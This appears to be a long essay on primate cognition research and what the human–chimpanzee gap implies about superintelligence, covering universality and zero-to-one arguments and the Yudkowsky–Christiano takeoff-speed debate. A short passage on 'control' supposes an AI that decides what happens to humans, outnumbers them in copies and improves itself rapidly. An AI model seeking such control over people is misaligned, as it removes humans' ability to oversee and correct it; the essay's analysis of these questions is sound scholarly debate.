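On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time and orangutans about 59%, though chimpanzees did better than children at using a stick. On the social tasks, children were right about 74% of the time and the apes 33 to 36%. The largest difference was in copying, where most children solved the problem after a demonstration and most apes failed.

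Herrmann and colleagues proposed that humans have special skills for learning from others, which develop early and then make everything else easier to learn. They argued that if humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on both kinds of task.

The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the test compared animals close to adulthood with children who had barely learned to talk and would improve for another fifteen years or more. The result therefore doesn't show that chimpanzees are as good as humans at physical reasoning, though it is often remembered that way.

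The tests also seem too coarse to measure a large gap. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave them to 18 macaques and baboons in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, and the results were largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found a similar result in ravens. If a toddler, a chimpanzee and a raven all do about equally well on the physical half of a test, we can't learn much from the test about how far an engineer is ahead of any of them.

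The social half has a different weakness. A human experimenter tested every participant, so the children, unlike the apes, dealt with their own species. Such small details can change results. *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?*, an extract from Frans de Waal's 2016 book, describes capuchin monkeys that did badly at recognising faces on the one day of the week when a nervous student volunteer worked. They improved once she left the project.

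Apes have done better in social experiments designed around what they care about. The review *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes chimpanzees that knew an object was gone but looked towards the place where a person still thought it was. Wild chimpanzees also direct information to group members who lack it. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye hid a treat, sometimes letting a human partner see where it went. The three bonobos they tested, close relatives of chimpanzees, pointed to the treat sooner and more often when the partner hadn't seen.

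Reasoning about evidence may also be less exclusively human than it seemed in 2007. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf and colleagues let chimpanzees choose between two boxes after a clue about which contained food, then gave them a clue pointing to the other box. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the new clue was stronger than the old one and to keep their first choice when it was weaker. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi* (2026), Bastos and Krupenye pretended to pour juice into two empty cups and then to empty one of them. When asked where the juice was, the bonobo Kanzi chose the cup that still held pretend juice about two times in three.

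Kanzi had spent his life among people who taught him to communicate with symbols, so he was not a typical bonobo. His results show what an ape can learn with unusual help. The measured gap between the species depends on which ape and which human researchers test.

### Where chimpanzees win

The chimpanzee Ayumu is famous for beating people at a memory test. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa taught chimpanzees the order of the numerals 1 to 9 and then showed five numerals scattered over a touchscreen. After a fixed time, white squares replaced the numerals, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they had covered. When the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80% of trials right. At 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move around the screen, Ayumu stayed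 near 80% while the students fell to about 40%.

Ayumu had years of practice that the students lacked. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans as a function of practice*, gave two people extended training, and both reached Ayumu's accuracy with five numerals. De Waal replies that Ayumu can remember nine with 80% accuracy, which he says no human has managed. Unlike in the 210-millisecond test, the squares in the nine-numeral version de Waal describes cover the numerals only when the player touches the first one, so Ayumu could look for as long as he liked before starting.

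A trained young chimpanzee and a trained adult human are probably about equally good at remembering five numerals seen for a fifth of a second. Even a tie is surprising, because it means humans do not have a large lead in every component of thought. But Ayumu, the young chimpanzee, was the best of the chimpanzees tested, and his mother, Ai, did worse at the shortest exposure, much as the human students did.

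Chimpanzees have also outperformed humans in simple competitive games. Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, had pairs of players repeatedly choose left or right on separate screens. One player won if both chose the same side, and the other won if they chose different sides. A predictable player loses, so the best strategy in game theory is to choose at random with particular probabilities.

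These probabilities can be counterintuitive. Suppose the matcher earns 3 pieces of apple for a match on the left and 1 for a match on the right, while the opponent earns 2 for any mismatch. Write q for the probability that the opponent chooses left and p for the probability that the matcher does. Each player has to leave the other with nothing to gain by favouring a side:

- the matcher is indifferent when 3q = 1 − q, so q = 1/4
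- the opponent is indifferent when 2(1 − p) = 2p, so p = 1/2

The matcher should therefore choose left only half the time, even though a match there earns three times as much. The opponent should change behaviour instead, by mostly avoiding the left.

The experimenters scored players by how close their choices came to the recommended probabilities, and the chimpanzees did better than Japanese students or men from Bossou, a village in Guinea. A player can end up near those probabilities over hundreds of rounds without understanding strategy, by remembering recent rounds well and shifting towards whatever has been winning. People may do worse because they look for patterns or try to cooperate.

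### What each species passes on

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that each generation inherits and adds to, until it exceeds what one individual could invent. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that cumulative culture explains most of the human lead over other primates. On his account, our ancestors became better at learning from each other, which gave them better tools and food, and these favoured bigger brains and even better learning.

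One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people made flour from nardoo, a fern that can be harmful without proper preparation. The explorers ate large amounts without following the whole procedure and grew steadily weaker. Burke and Wills died, while their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were no less intelligent than other people, but they lacked a recipe that one person was unlikely to work out in a few weeks while short of food.

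Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) puts the idea into a formula. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than their model, but a few do better by luck or insight. The average skill then changes by:

- Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how much skill a typical learner loses in copying, and β is how widely learners' results vary. If α is 7 and β is 1, skill holds steady in a population of about 616 learners. It rises by 2.3 units a generation with ten times as many learners and falls by 2.3 with a tenth as many. A larger population can therefore accumulate technology that a smaller one would lose, even if individuals in both are equally intelligent.

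Henrich applied the formula to Tasmania, where people lost the use of bone tools and some other techniques after rising seas cut them off from the mainland. Archaeologists dispute the example. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen et al., 2016) argues that neither the archaeological record nor the data on recent foragers supports the predicted link between population size and cultural complexity. The formula shows that culture could produce a large gap between equally able groups, but not that population size did so in any particular case.

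Experiments give better evidence of how apes and children differ here. In *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture*, Dean and colleagues (2012) gave chimpanzees and children a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. After more than 30 hours, one of the 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, at least two children reached it in far less time. The children copied each other, explained what to do and sometimes gave away their rewards, which the chimpanzees hardly ever did.

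Chimpanzees appear able to learn a skill from each other that they fail to invent alone, though some researchers concluded that apes never do this. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia, 66 chimpanzees in total, a machine that released peanuts. To get them, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None of them solved it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee from each group and returned them as demonstrators, and over the next three months 14 others learned the skill.

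Chimpanzees can therefore pass on at least one skill that their group had failed to invent. Humans supplied the original solution, however, and the experiment doesn't show chimpanzees improving it. This kind of learning may not require a large brain. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges et al., 2024) found that some bees learned a two-step way to open a box by watching a trained bee, although untrained bees never discovered it on their own.

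Human techniques may accumulate because of how people copy each other. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* summarises earlier work in which apes watching someone use a tool attended mainly to the result, while children also copied the actions. Attending to the result works well when the method is obvious, but badly for something like preparing nardoo, where a learner can't see the benefit of each step and may not notice the effect of skipping one for weeks.

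### A difference in kind or in capacity

Psychologists disagree about what produces these differences. In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue that other animals can notice that two things look alike, but only humans reason about the roles that things play in a relation. A person can see that a parent is to a child as a tree is to an acorn, though none of the four looks much like another.

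Much of the dispute concerns a test in which an animal sees a pair of identical shapes, AA, and must match it to BB or CD. Choosing BB appears to require noticing that both pairs share the relation "same". Some chimpanzees pass after training. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass without any concept of sameness, by judging how varied each picture looks. AA and BB are both uniform, while CD isn't. They reinterpret many other successes in the same way, including apparent cases of apes inferring others' mental states and understanding causes.

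In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Cantlon and Piantadosi argue instead that humans have the same basic mechanisms as other primates but can process more information with them. A mind that can take in, hold and combine more information can build longer sentences, deeper plans and more abstract concepts without a specialized mechanism for any of them. This would fit Herculano-Houzel's view that the human brain is larger but follows the ordinary primate rule.

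A modest difference in capacity can look like a difference in kind. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an error at any step ruins it. An animal that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. If the task has 100 steps, the first animal almost never succeeds, while the second succeeds in more than a third of attempts. An observer who saw only the longer task might conclude that one species had an ability the other lacked.

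Training experiments can help distinguish the two views, because practice should slightly reduce the effect of limited capacity but shouldn't make up for a missing mechanism. Ferrigno and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, taught participants to arrange symbols in nested order, like the brackets in ( [ ] ). Many researchers had considered this structure uniquely human. Monkeys learned the nested order and applied it to new symbols, but needed more training than people did. This favours the capacity view, although a critic like Penn could again look for a simpler rule that gives the same answers. Ayumu's performance is harder to reconcile with the capacity view, since humans don't seem to have better memory for briefly glimpsed numerals.

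De Waal thinks claims of a difference in kind are hardly compatible with evolution, and calls them "Neo-Creationism". He singles out the primatologist Marc Hauser's guess that the gap between human and chimpanzee cognition is greater than that between chimpanzee and beetle cognition. De Waal is right that human and ape brains have the same regions and use the same chemical signals. But shared ancestry guarantees only that the differences evolved in steps. Every species between us and our common ancestor with chimpanzees is extinct, so human and chimpanzee cognition could still differ greatly.

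For the components of thought, the evidence seems to me to favour a difference in capacity, since apes keep turning out to have more than earlier tests suggested. The evidence is weaker on whether enough extra capacity would ever give an ape language or algebra. This matters to anyone who wants to define superintelligence by the same margin over humans that humans have over apes, because another system could match an amount of extra capacity, but the gap has no obvious size if it consists of having an ability that another species lacks.

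### Which human takes the test

Toddlers from Leipzig are a narrow sample of humans. Psychologists have rarely tested tool use in children outside industrialised societies, according to the cross-cultural study of tool invention, so the "human children" in these experiments are usually children who grew up with plastic toys, picture books and attentive adults.

Young children are also much better at learning solutions than at finding them. Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Making tools isn't child's play*, gave children a straight piece of bendable wire and a small bucket at the bottom of a tube. Three- to five-year-olds consistently failed to think of bending the wire into a hook, something a New Caledonian crow had done in 2002. After one demonstration, even the youngest children found it easy. A four-year-old therefore ranks behind that crow at invention, despite learning very well from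 a demonstration.

Adults who have missed part of their cultural inheritance show something similar. In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen and colleagues studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up without access to a sign language and communicated with gestures they had invented. They had jobs, used money and lived among people who could count. But when a set had more than three objects, they didn't consistently match its number with a second set. In *Use of numbers by a chimpanzee* (1985), Matsuzawa reported that the chimpanzee Ai had learned to label sets of up to six objects with the correct numeral. An ape with years of lessons can therefore do something with numbers that an intelligent adult without a counting system finds hard. Humans are still better at mathematics than chimpanzees, since most people pick up counting in early childhood and Ai needed a research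 programme.

Adult foragers have no modern schooling, but they have inherited a great deal of knowledge from earlier generations. *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* (Kaplan et al., 2000) compared how foragers and chimpanzees feed themselves. Chimpanzees find most of their own food from about the age of five, largely by picking fruit and leaves. Forager children eat more than they produce until their late teens or so, because hunting and digging up hidden foods take years to learn. Skilled adults produce a large surplus, which feeds the children. Foragers are therefore much worse than chimpanzees at getting food at age six, but much better at thirty-five.

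Schooling also changes the comparison, even on tests meant to measure the individual. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ scores by about one to five points. A modern adult with a phone can also find a route across an unfamiliar country or translate a menu, but surveyors, linguists and engineers did much of the work behind both. Chimpanzees have nothing comparable to draw on, so a test that allows the phone compares them with human civilisation, not just with one person.

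## Whether an AI could exceed humans as humans exceed chimpanzees

Some writers doubt that an AI could ever be as far ahead of us as we are ahead of chimpanzees, though they may still expect it to surpass us. They think our lead over chimpanzees includes a step that no later mind can repeat, either because people can already learn anything learnable or because nobody can invent language and technology a second time.

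### The universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, defends the idea that people can learn anything in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His argument is roughly this:

1. A human brain can run any program that a computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. Technology can give people as much speed and memory as any other thinker has.
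3. Humans can create explanations, and no thinker has a higher ability than that.
4. Humans can therefore understand anything that an AI can, although the AI may get there sooner.

Deutsch thinks animals can't create explanations at all. Patel raised the case of a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps at a door handle without ever having seen another cat do it. Deutsch attributed this to an elaborate inherited program, like the one that lets a wolf chase a rabbit between trees it has never seen, and noted that animals can't tell a story about the chase. If he is right, humans differ from chimpanzees in kind, but an AI could differ from humans only in degree.

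The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something else, part of the world has no explanation we could ever grasp, and he regards believing that as little better than believing in Greek gods.

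That comparison seems unfair. Quantum theory isn't supernatural just because chimpanzees can't understand it, and some other theory could be equally natural but beyond us. A participant in the thread adds that nobody could recognise such a theory, because people would notice only that they were confused. Our failure to find one is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Some evidence does support Deutsch, though. People can usually work out what an animal is doing and why, which would be surprising if no species could follow another's way of thinking.

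### Where universality begins

An all-or-nothing ability must have a threshold. Patel cited a literacy survey in which 21 to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level, meaning they couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have invented a quantum algorithm. Deutsch replied that faulty brains can't explain a share that large, so the cause must be what these people had learned and wanted to learn. He gave the example of some of his relatives, who had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

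Patel answered that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that inherited differences matter a great deal. Deutsch suggested that parents might be unknowingly responding to some trait the twins share. This is possible, but researchers can't test it until someone names the trait.

If universality begins at an IQ of 90, then a person who scores 95 differs in kind from one who scores 85, but nobody has found such a break. If Deutsch instead counts every healthy person as universal, then the difference between someone who can't add up a deposit slip and someone who invents a quantum algorithm is only one of degree, and an AI could be at least that far ahead of the inventor. Universality could also come in degrees, in which case an AI could have more of it than any human.

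A chimpanzee able to argue might have made a case similar to Deutsch's before humans appeared. It could have said that ants follow fixed routines, whereas chimpanzees learn from their mothers and solve new problems, so the only possible improvement would be a faster chimpanzee. Deutsch has a better reason for placing humans at the top, because computer scientists have found no physical machine that can compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory couldn't.

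That result is about computing, but the argument depends on a similar result about learning, and no theorem shows that human learning is the highest kind. An ant's nervous system might also be able to run any program if it had enough memory, but ants can't learn algebra.

The premise that technology can remove our limits of speed and memory is harder to defend for working memory, the information a person can hold in mind at once. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), the AI researcher Kaj Sotala points out that working memory isn't like the memory chips in a computer. Some psychologists think it depends partly on how well a person separates relevant information from irrelevant. Someone who simulated a brain on a computer couldn't enlarge its working memory just by adding chips. A notebook stores more facts, but its owner still has to think about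 them a few at a time. The owner can also follow written steps to an answer without understanding it, like the person in Searle's thought experiment.

Connecting the extra memory directly to the brain might solve this, but it would also change the baseline. A participant in the thread on Deutsch accepts that a gradually augmented person could come to understand anything. This future self might still be unable to explain it to the present one, just as an adult can't explain to a five-year-old how group theory applies to semiconductors. Deutsch guesses that altering an ape's brain at the level of neurons could give it a full human intellect. If upgrades on that scale count, chimpanzees can understand quantum theory too. Deutsch would reply that the ape needs a new program, whereas we need only more speed and memory. But if Sotala is right about working memory, we might need a partial redesign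 as well.

### When centuries amount to never

In the universality argument, humans have unlimited time. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his last theorem in about 1637, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. An AI that did all the same work a thousand times faster would have taken about four months. Fermat died in 1665, so for him a proof that took until 1994 might as well have been impossible, but humanity lasted long enough to get it. Whether a task that takes centuries is effectively impossible therefore depends on whether the baseline is a person or a species, and on whether the answer is still useful when it arrives.

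Greater speed doesn't always help much. A planner who considers ten options at every step must examine ten times as many plans to look one step further ahead, so a million times more computing power lets the planner look only six steps further. If all useful thinking worked this way, even an enormous speed advantage would produce only slightly better plans.

Genewein and colleagues accept that problems like this can become too large for any computer, but note that the known limits often describe the worst case and that approximate answers are often good enough. They attribute most progress in search, including in chess, to better ways of deciding what to ignore. If a planner can narrow ten options to two at each step, it can look about 20 steps ahead with the computing power it previously needed to look six steps ahead. A better method can therefore help more than a faster machine, and people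 can also learn the method once someone has found it.

### The zero-to-one argument

Vinding accepts that humans outperform chimpanzees at a wide range of mental tasks, but he traces the most important differences to culture:

1. Modern humans have symbolic language, which makes science possible, and technology that each generation improves.
2. Chimpanzees have neither, so each of these was a step from zero to one.
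3. Nobody can take such a step twice, and later progress can only extend it.
4. An AI can therefore know more than we do and build better machines, but it can't stand in the same relation to us as we do to chimpanzees.

Vinding's examples include astronomy and biology. Physicists already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so an AI could improve those predictions only slightly. Biologists have likewise worked out the basic history of life on Earth, which nobody can discover again. Vinding also dates the leap to long after the human and chimpanzee lines separated. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn mathematics as we do, but had nobody to teach them.

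The claim that chimpanzees start from zero is too strong. They can pass on a skill that their group had failed to invent, and the bonobo Kanzi learned to communicate with symbols. Whether a baseline is zero can also depend on what we count. Vinding says that humans have gone from harvesting no energy, apart from what they digest, to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. But if we count food, eight billion people who each eat about 10 million joules a day take in nearly 30 quintillion joules a year. If humanity harvests 600 quintillion, that is about twenty times the energy in its food. This is a very large increase, but another twentyfold increase is at least imaginable.

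A more serious problem is that other steps from zero to one may remain, even though nobody can invent language again. Our list includes only steps that humans have already taken, and before language existed nobody could have named it as the missing step. One candidate is the ability to copy a trained mind, since developers can already copy a trained AI but people can't copy their own minds.

Vinding could reply that copying only speeds up what humans already do by teaching. But someone could equally describe human technology as a faster version of what chimpanzees do when they learn from each other. The argument lacks the rule it needs for telling a new step from an extension of an old one.

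The zero-to-one argument is stronger when applied to understanding. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who rejects the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson thinks goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly about anything, whereas we have sciences of how minds work. The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar point about a Matrioshka brain, an imaginary computer built around a star. Physics limits how much it could compute, and game theory and evolutionary theory describe how programs inside it might compete.

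Naam's limit is easy to estimate. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 joules a second, so a computer that used all of it could erase at most about 1.3 × 10^47 bits a second. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, can make this calculation, but it doesn't help them work out what the computer is calculating or what it will do next.

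### Whether humans are near the minimum

The opposing case starts from how recently humans became capable of civilisation. Nick Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that we are probably close to the stupidest possible species that could start a technological civilisation, because we started one as soon as any species could. Evolution is slow, and human brains have changed little in the past 20,000 years. If our slightly less capable ancestors couldn't build a civilisation, we have had no time to evolve far beyond the minimum ability needed.

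In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), James Miles seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He argues that natural selection stops making a species smarter once shared ideas, rather than kinship, hold its groups together. He therefore expects any intelligent aliens to have an average IQ of around 100, like us. But if selection stops as soon as culture begins, a species never becomes much smarter than it needs to be to have culture. Miles's ceiling for evolved minds would then be very close to Bostrom's minimum. The ceiling doesn't apply to machines, which engineers can keep improving for as long as they have funding.

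If Joseph Henrich is right that early culture favoured bigger brains, selection for intelligence continued long after culture began, and modern humans could be well above the minimum intelligence needed for it. The long delay before people took up farming might mean that they were barely intelligent enough to do it. But a change in climate may have mattered more, since several groups began farming independently in the millennia after the last ice age.

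Even if we are near the minimum, the maximum could be just above us. Sotala thinks that would be a strange coincidence, because the limits on human brains have little to do with how useful intelligence is. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the brain uses a lot of energy. Nerve signals are slow and unreliable, and as a brain grows, wiring takes up an increasing share of its volume. None of these limits applies to a data centre in the same form.

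He also cites evidence that greater ability still leads to greater achievement at the top of the human range. A study that has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people over several decades compared the highest and lowest quarters of the top 1%. In the lowest quarter, 20% earned a doctorate, 3.8% a patent and 0.4% tenure at one of the top 50 American universities. In the highest quarter, the figures were 32%, 7.5% and 3%. Ambition and opportunity may explain part of this difference. The trend shows no sign of flattening within the group studied, though it could flatten just beyond it.

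### What digital minds have and what limits them

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve. The table adds the nearest human equivalent of each, and an assessment of whether the advantage would be a step from zero to one in Vinding's sense.

| Advantage of a digital mind | Nearest human equivalent | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in and produces information faster | Reading, speaking, typing | Degree |
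| Thinks faster | Thinking at a roughly fixed speed | Degree |
| Holds far more in working memory and memorises more | A few items at once, plus notes | Degree |
| Moves to better hardware | None | Zero to one |
| Makes exact copies of itself, including its memories | None | Zero to one |
| Shares its learning directly with other copies | Teaching | Degree, or arguably zero to one |

Differences in degree can still be enormous. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. One professor who knew the Polish economy used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict how it would respond to the end of socialism. He did fairly well, but overestimated how fast unemployment would rise, because he hadn't allowed for the government's reluctance to close unproductive factories.

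Three causes form three pairs that could interact, while 1,000 causes form 499,500. A person with a notebook who checked one pair a minute during working hours would need about four years, and the economy would change in that time. Computer models with thousands of variables already exist, but Sotala thinks one that could combine many kinds of knowledge as flexibly as a person does would need much more computing power.

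Thinking about several things at once would add to this. Sotala imagines an AI that researches many parts of a question simultaneously while one process keeps track of the whole. Forecasting teams do something similar, but each member has to read much of the same material and can share conclusions only as fast as they can write. An AI whose processes directly shared what they learned would avoid both delays.

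A capable AI system can be copied to create a workforce. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and faster chips, is growing about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, there would be enough to run 10 billion copies of today's AI for each one running now, which is more than the number of people on Earth. These copies would help mainly with work that can easily be split among them.

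The same advantages could also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues mention an argument by the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence that slow communication forces people to compress what they know into deep, general ideas. A machine that can send and receive everything might never learn to do that. They reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up at least some human abstractions, but are unsure whether that is enough.

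They also list limits that would apply to any AI. Information can't travel faster than light, some experiments have to run in real time, and building things takes time and energy. Measurements are never perfectly precise. Some problems would take any computer too long to solve, and mathematicians have proved that others have no general solution.

These limits apply to people as well, so they don't rule out AI being far ahead of us. The fastest human nerves carry signals at about 120 metres a second, roughly 2.5 million times slower than light. Genewein and colleagues say the limits don't settle whether a superintelligence could do something specific, such as cure ageing.

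The limit on prediction may matter most for planning. In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate allow only about 20 more days of useful forecasting. Better reasoning can't make up for missing measurements. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at long-term political forecasting than newspaper readers, which suggests some events are too chaotic for anyone to predict.

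Tetlock's later work shows that people hadn't reached the limit on shorter questions. He and his colleagues ran a forecasting contest and scored each forecast by how much probability it gave to what actually happened. With p for that probability, the score on a yes-or-no question is:

- Brier score = 2(1 − p)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a 50-50 guess scores 0.5. By the end of the first year, the best participants, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, scored 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others. That is like always giving the right answer a probability of 65% instead of 57%. Superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

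Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts and had many questions to answer, so Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors than everyone else. They couldn't have forecast three times as far ahead if doing so had required exponentially more thinking. This shows that ordinary forecasters had a lot of room to improve, but not how much anyone could improve on the superforecasters.

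### Which kinds of superiority remain possible

X can be strongly superintelligent relative to Y in margin, reach, opacity or control, and the two arguments bear on each of these differently.

| Meaning | Universality argument | Zero-to-one argument |
|---|---|---|
| Margin: X far outperforms Y | Leaves it open | Rules out only a lead over a baseline of zero |
| Reach: X solves what Y never could | Rules it out only if people get unlimited time and upgrades | Leaves it open |
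| Opacity: Y can't understand X | Rules out permanent opacity, on the same condition | Rules out total opacity |
| Control: X decides what happens to Y | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |

An AI could far exceed humans even if both arguments are sound. Deutsch accepts that a machine could be faster and have more memory, which is enough to far outperform humans at any task with a deadline. Vinding's argument shows that an AI's lead over humans in science can't be infinite, as ours over chimpanzees arguably is, because humans do some science. An AI that did a thousand times as much good research as humanity would still be consistent with his premises.

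Deutsch's argument rules out any problem that an AI could solve and humans never could, provided that human learning is universal and that humans have unlimited time and can rebuild their own brains. The argument doesn't apply to people as they are now with only a century to work, so some problems could be beyond them in practice.

Hanson and Naam have the stronger argument on whether we could understand what sort of thing an AI is, since we can describe its goals, its hardware and the limits on its computing using concepts that no goldfish has. We may still not understand its individual decisions, just as a grandmaster may not understand a chess engine's moves.

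Neither argument is very relevant to control, which humans have mainly because of their knowledge and numbers. Both are compatible with an AI knowing more than we do and running as more copies than there are people.

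## The argument from human evolution to a sudden jump in AI

Some writers compare humans with chimpanzees to predict how AI will overtake us, as well as how far ahead it could get. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees a few million years ago, a short time for evolution, yet humans have landed on the Moon while chimpanzees still live in forests. If a few changes to an ape's brain made that much difference, a few changes to an AI might cause a similar jump in its ability.

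This argument is part of a longer dispute about takeoff. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes the dispute as iconic among transhumanists. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated it in 2008, and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, later replaced Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress.

### From apes to AI

Yudkowsky set out the argument in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). Its steps are roughly these:

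1. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only about five million years ago.
2. Their brains still have much the same anatomy, so the changes since then were probably small.
3. Humans nevertheless became vastly more capable.
4. The design of minds therefore probably has a threshold, where a small improvement brings a very large gain.
5. An AI that is improving steadily may reach the same threshold, and its ability would then jump.

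He wrote that the evidence only "lightly suggests" a threshold, because five million years is long enough for many complicated adaptations, each of which could have made the next one easier. He also warned that the comparison might not apply to AIs that programmers build.

Yudkowsky himself pointed out a further difficulty with step 4. Every one of our ancestors needed a working brain, so the last change must have turned a good brain into a far better one, unlike a missing gear whose addition makes a broken machine work. He could only guess what that change was. It might have been the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking, or greater curiosity, which would have put existing brainpower to new uses. If it was curiosity, he wouldn't expect AI to make the same jump, and he would expect AI to be effective at an earlier stage than human history suggests.

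A threshold isn't needed to explain a sudden rise, either. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky describes how farming led to surpluses and cities, which let some people specialise in one subject for life, and also led to writing. Such a chain of developments can look like a jump in the historical record even if the pressure behind it never changes.

Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used the same history to address a different question, whether minds become harder to improve as they get better. By his dates, evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million more to reach us. If each stage had been ten times harder than the one before, the second should have taken 32 million years. He accepts that three fossil species don't prove much, since nobody knows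 whether the two stages were equal improvements. But he thinks brain size also appears to have grown at a steady or slightly accelerating rate.

Genetics supports him to some extent. Write s for the reproductive advantage that a mutation gives and N for the size of the population. Then, approximately:

- chance that the mutation spreads to everyone = 2s
- generations it needs to do so = 2 ln(N)/s

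In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, which would take about 875 generations. A mutation with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and would take about 8,750 generations. So if each improvement to the brain had helped much less than the last, brain evolution would have almost stopped. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzees', even though they use about a fifth of the body's energy.

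However, the formulas measure reproductive advantage, not intelligence. Yudkowsky mentions, for example, that a tiny mental advantage can bring a large reproductive one if everyone wants the cleverest available mate. In that case, improvements could have kept spreading even as they became less useful for thinking.

Luck also complicates the argument from human evolution. Only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone to study its history, so an extremely unlikely event could look routine to us. Yudkowsky draws on work by Hanson, and by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, to argue that the step from ape to human probably wasn't that unlikely. If many burglars each have five hours to pick five locks, all of which usually take far longer, the few who succeed will tend to have spent similar amounts of time on each lock, however much the locks differ in difficulty. Likewise, the extremely unlikely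 steps in our history should be spread across billions of years, and the step from ape to human took only five million years, which is too short for it to be one of them.

If minds don't get much harder to improve as they become more capable, an AI that improves itself could progress very quickly, since each gain would speed up the search for the next. It could also add hardware far faster than evolution enlarged the brain. Both points support rapid progress, but they don't show that it would come in a sudden jump, because rapid progress can be smooth.

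The 2013 paper weakens the case for a threshold. Yudkowsky thinks natural selection for intelligence almost certainly became stronger among our ancestors, because the more they used their brains, the more their success depended on intelligence. The gap between humans and chimpanzees could therefore come from many ordinary improvements. He concludes that we can't be confident that minds became easier to improve as they developed, as a threshold would require.

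### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that the human example is weak evidence about whether AI progress will be continuous, mainly because evolution wasn't selecting for the abilities that make humans so powerful. A chimpanzee's chance of leaving descendants depends very little on whether it can design technology, do science or help its group accumulate knowledge. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at these things could therefore have been available for millions of years without spreading.

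The traits that natural selection favours can also change quickly. When an animal or its surroundings change, a skill that was nearly useless can become very useful. That skill may then improve rapidly, because selection has not yet made the easy improvements.

Even after knowledge became valuable, selection for it was weak compared with its eventual benefits. Natural selection can't favour a trait for benefits that only distant descendants will receive. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, although their group may gain enormously.

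Developers, by contrast, try to make AI useful at every stage. Christiano notes that features of a technology that nobody is trying to improve change abruptly all the time, but he expects continuous progress in whatever people are deliberately improving. He therefore expects AI's usefulness to rise fairly smoothly.

Dog breeding shows the difference. Suppose a breeder selects dogs only for speed for a hundred years and then starts selecting for herding. The dogs may become much better at herding within a few generations, but this doesn't mean herding ability has a threshold. A breeder who had selected for herding from the start would have seen no such jump.

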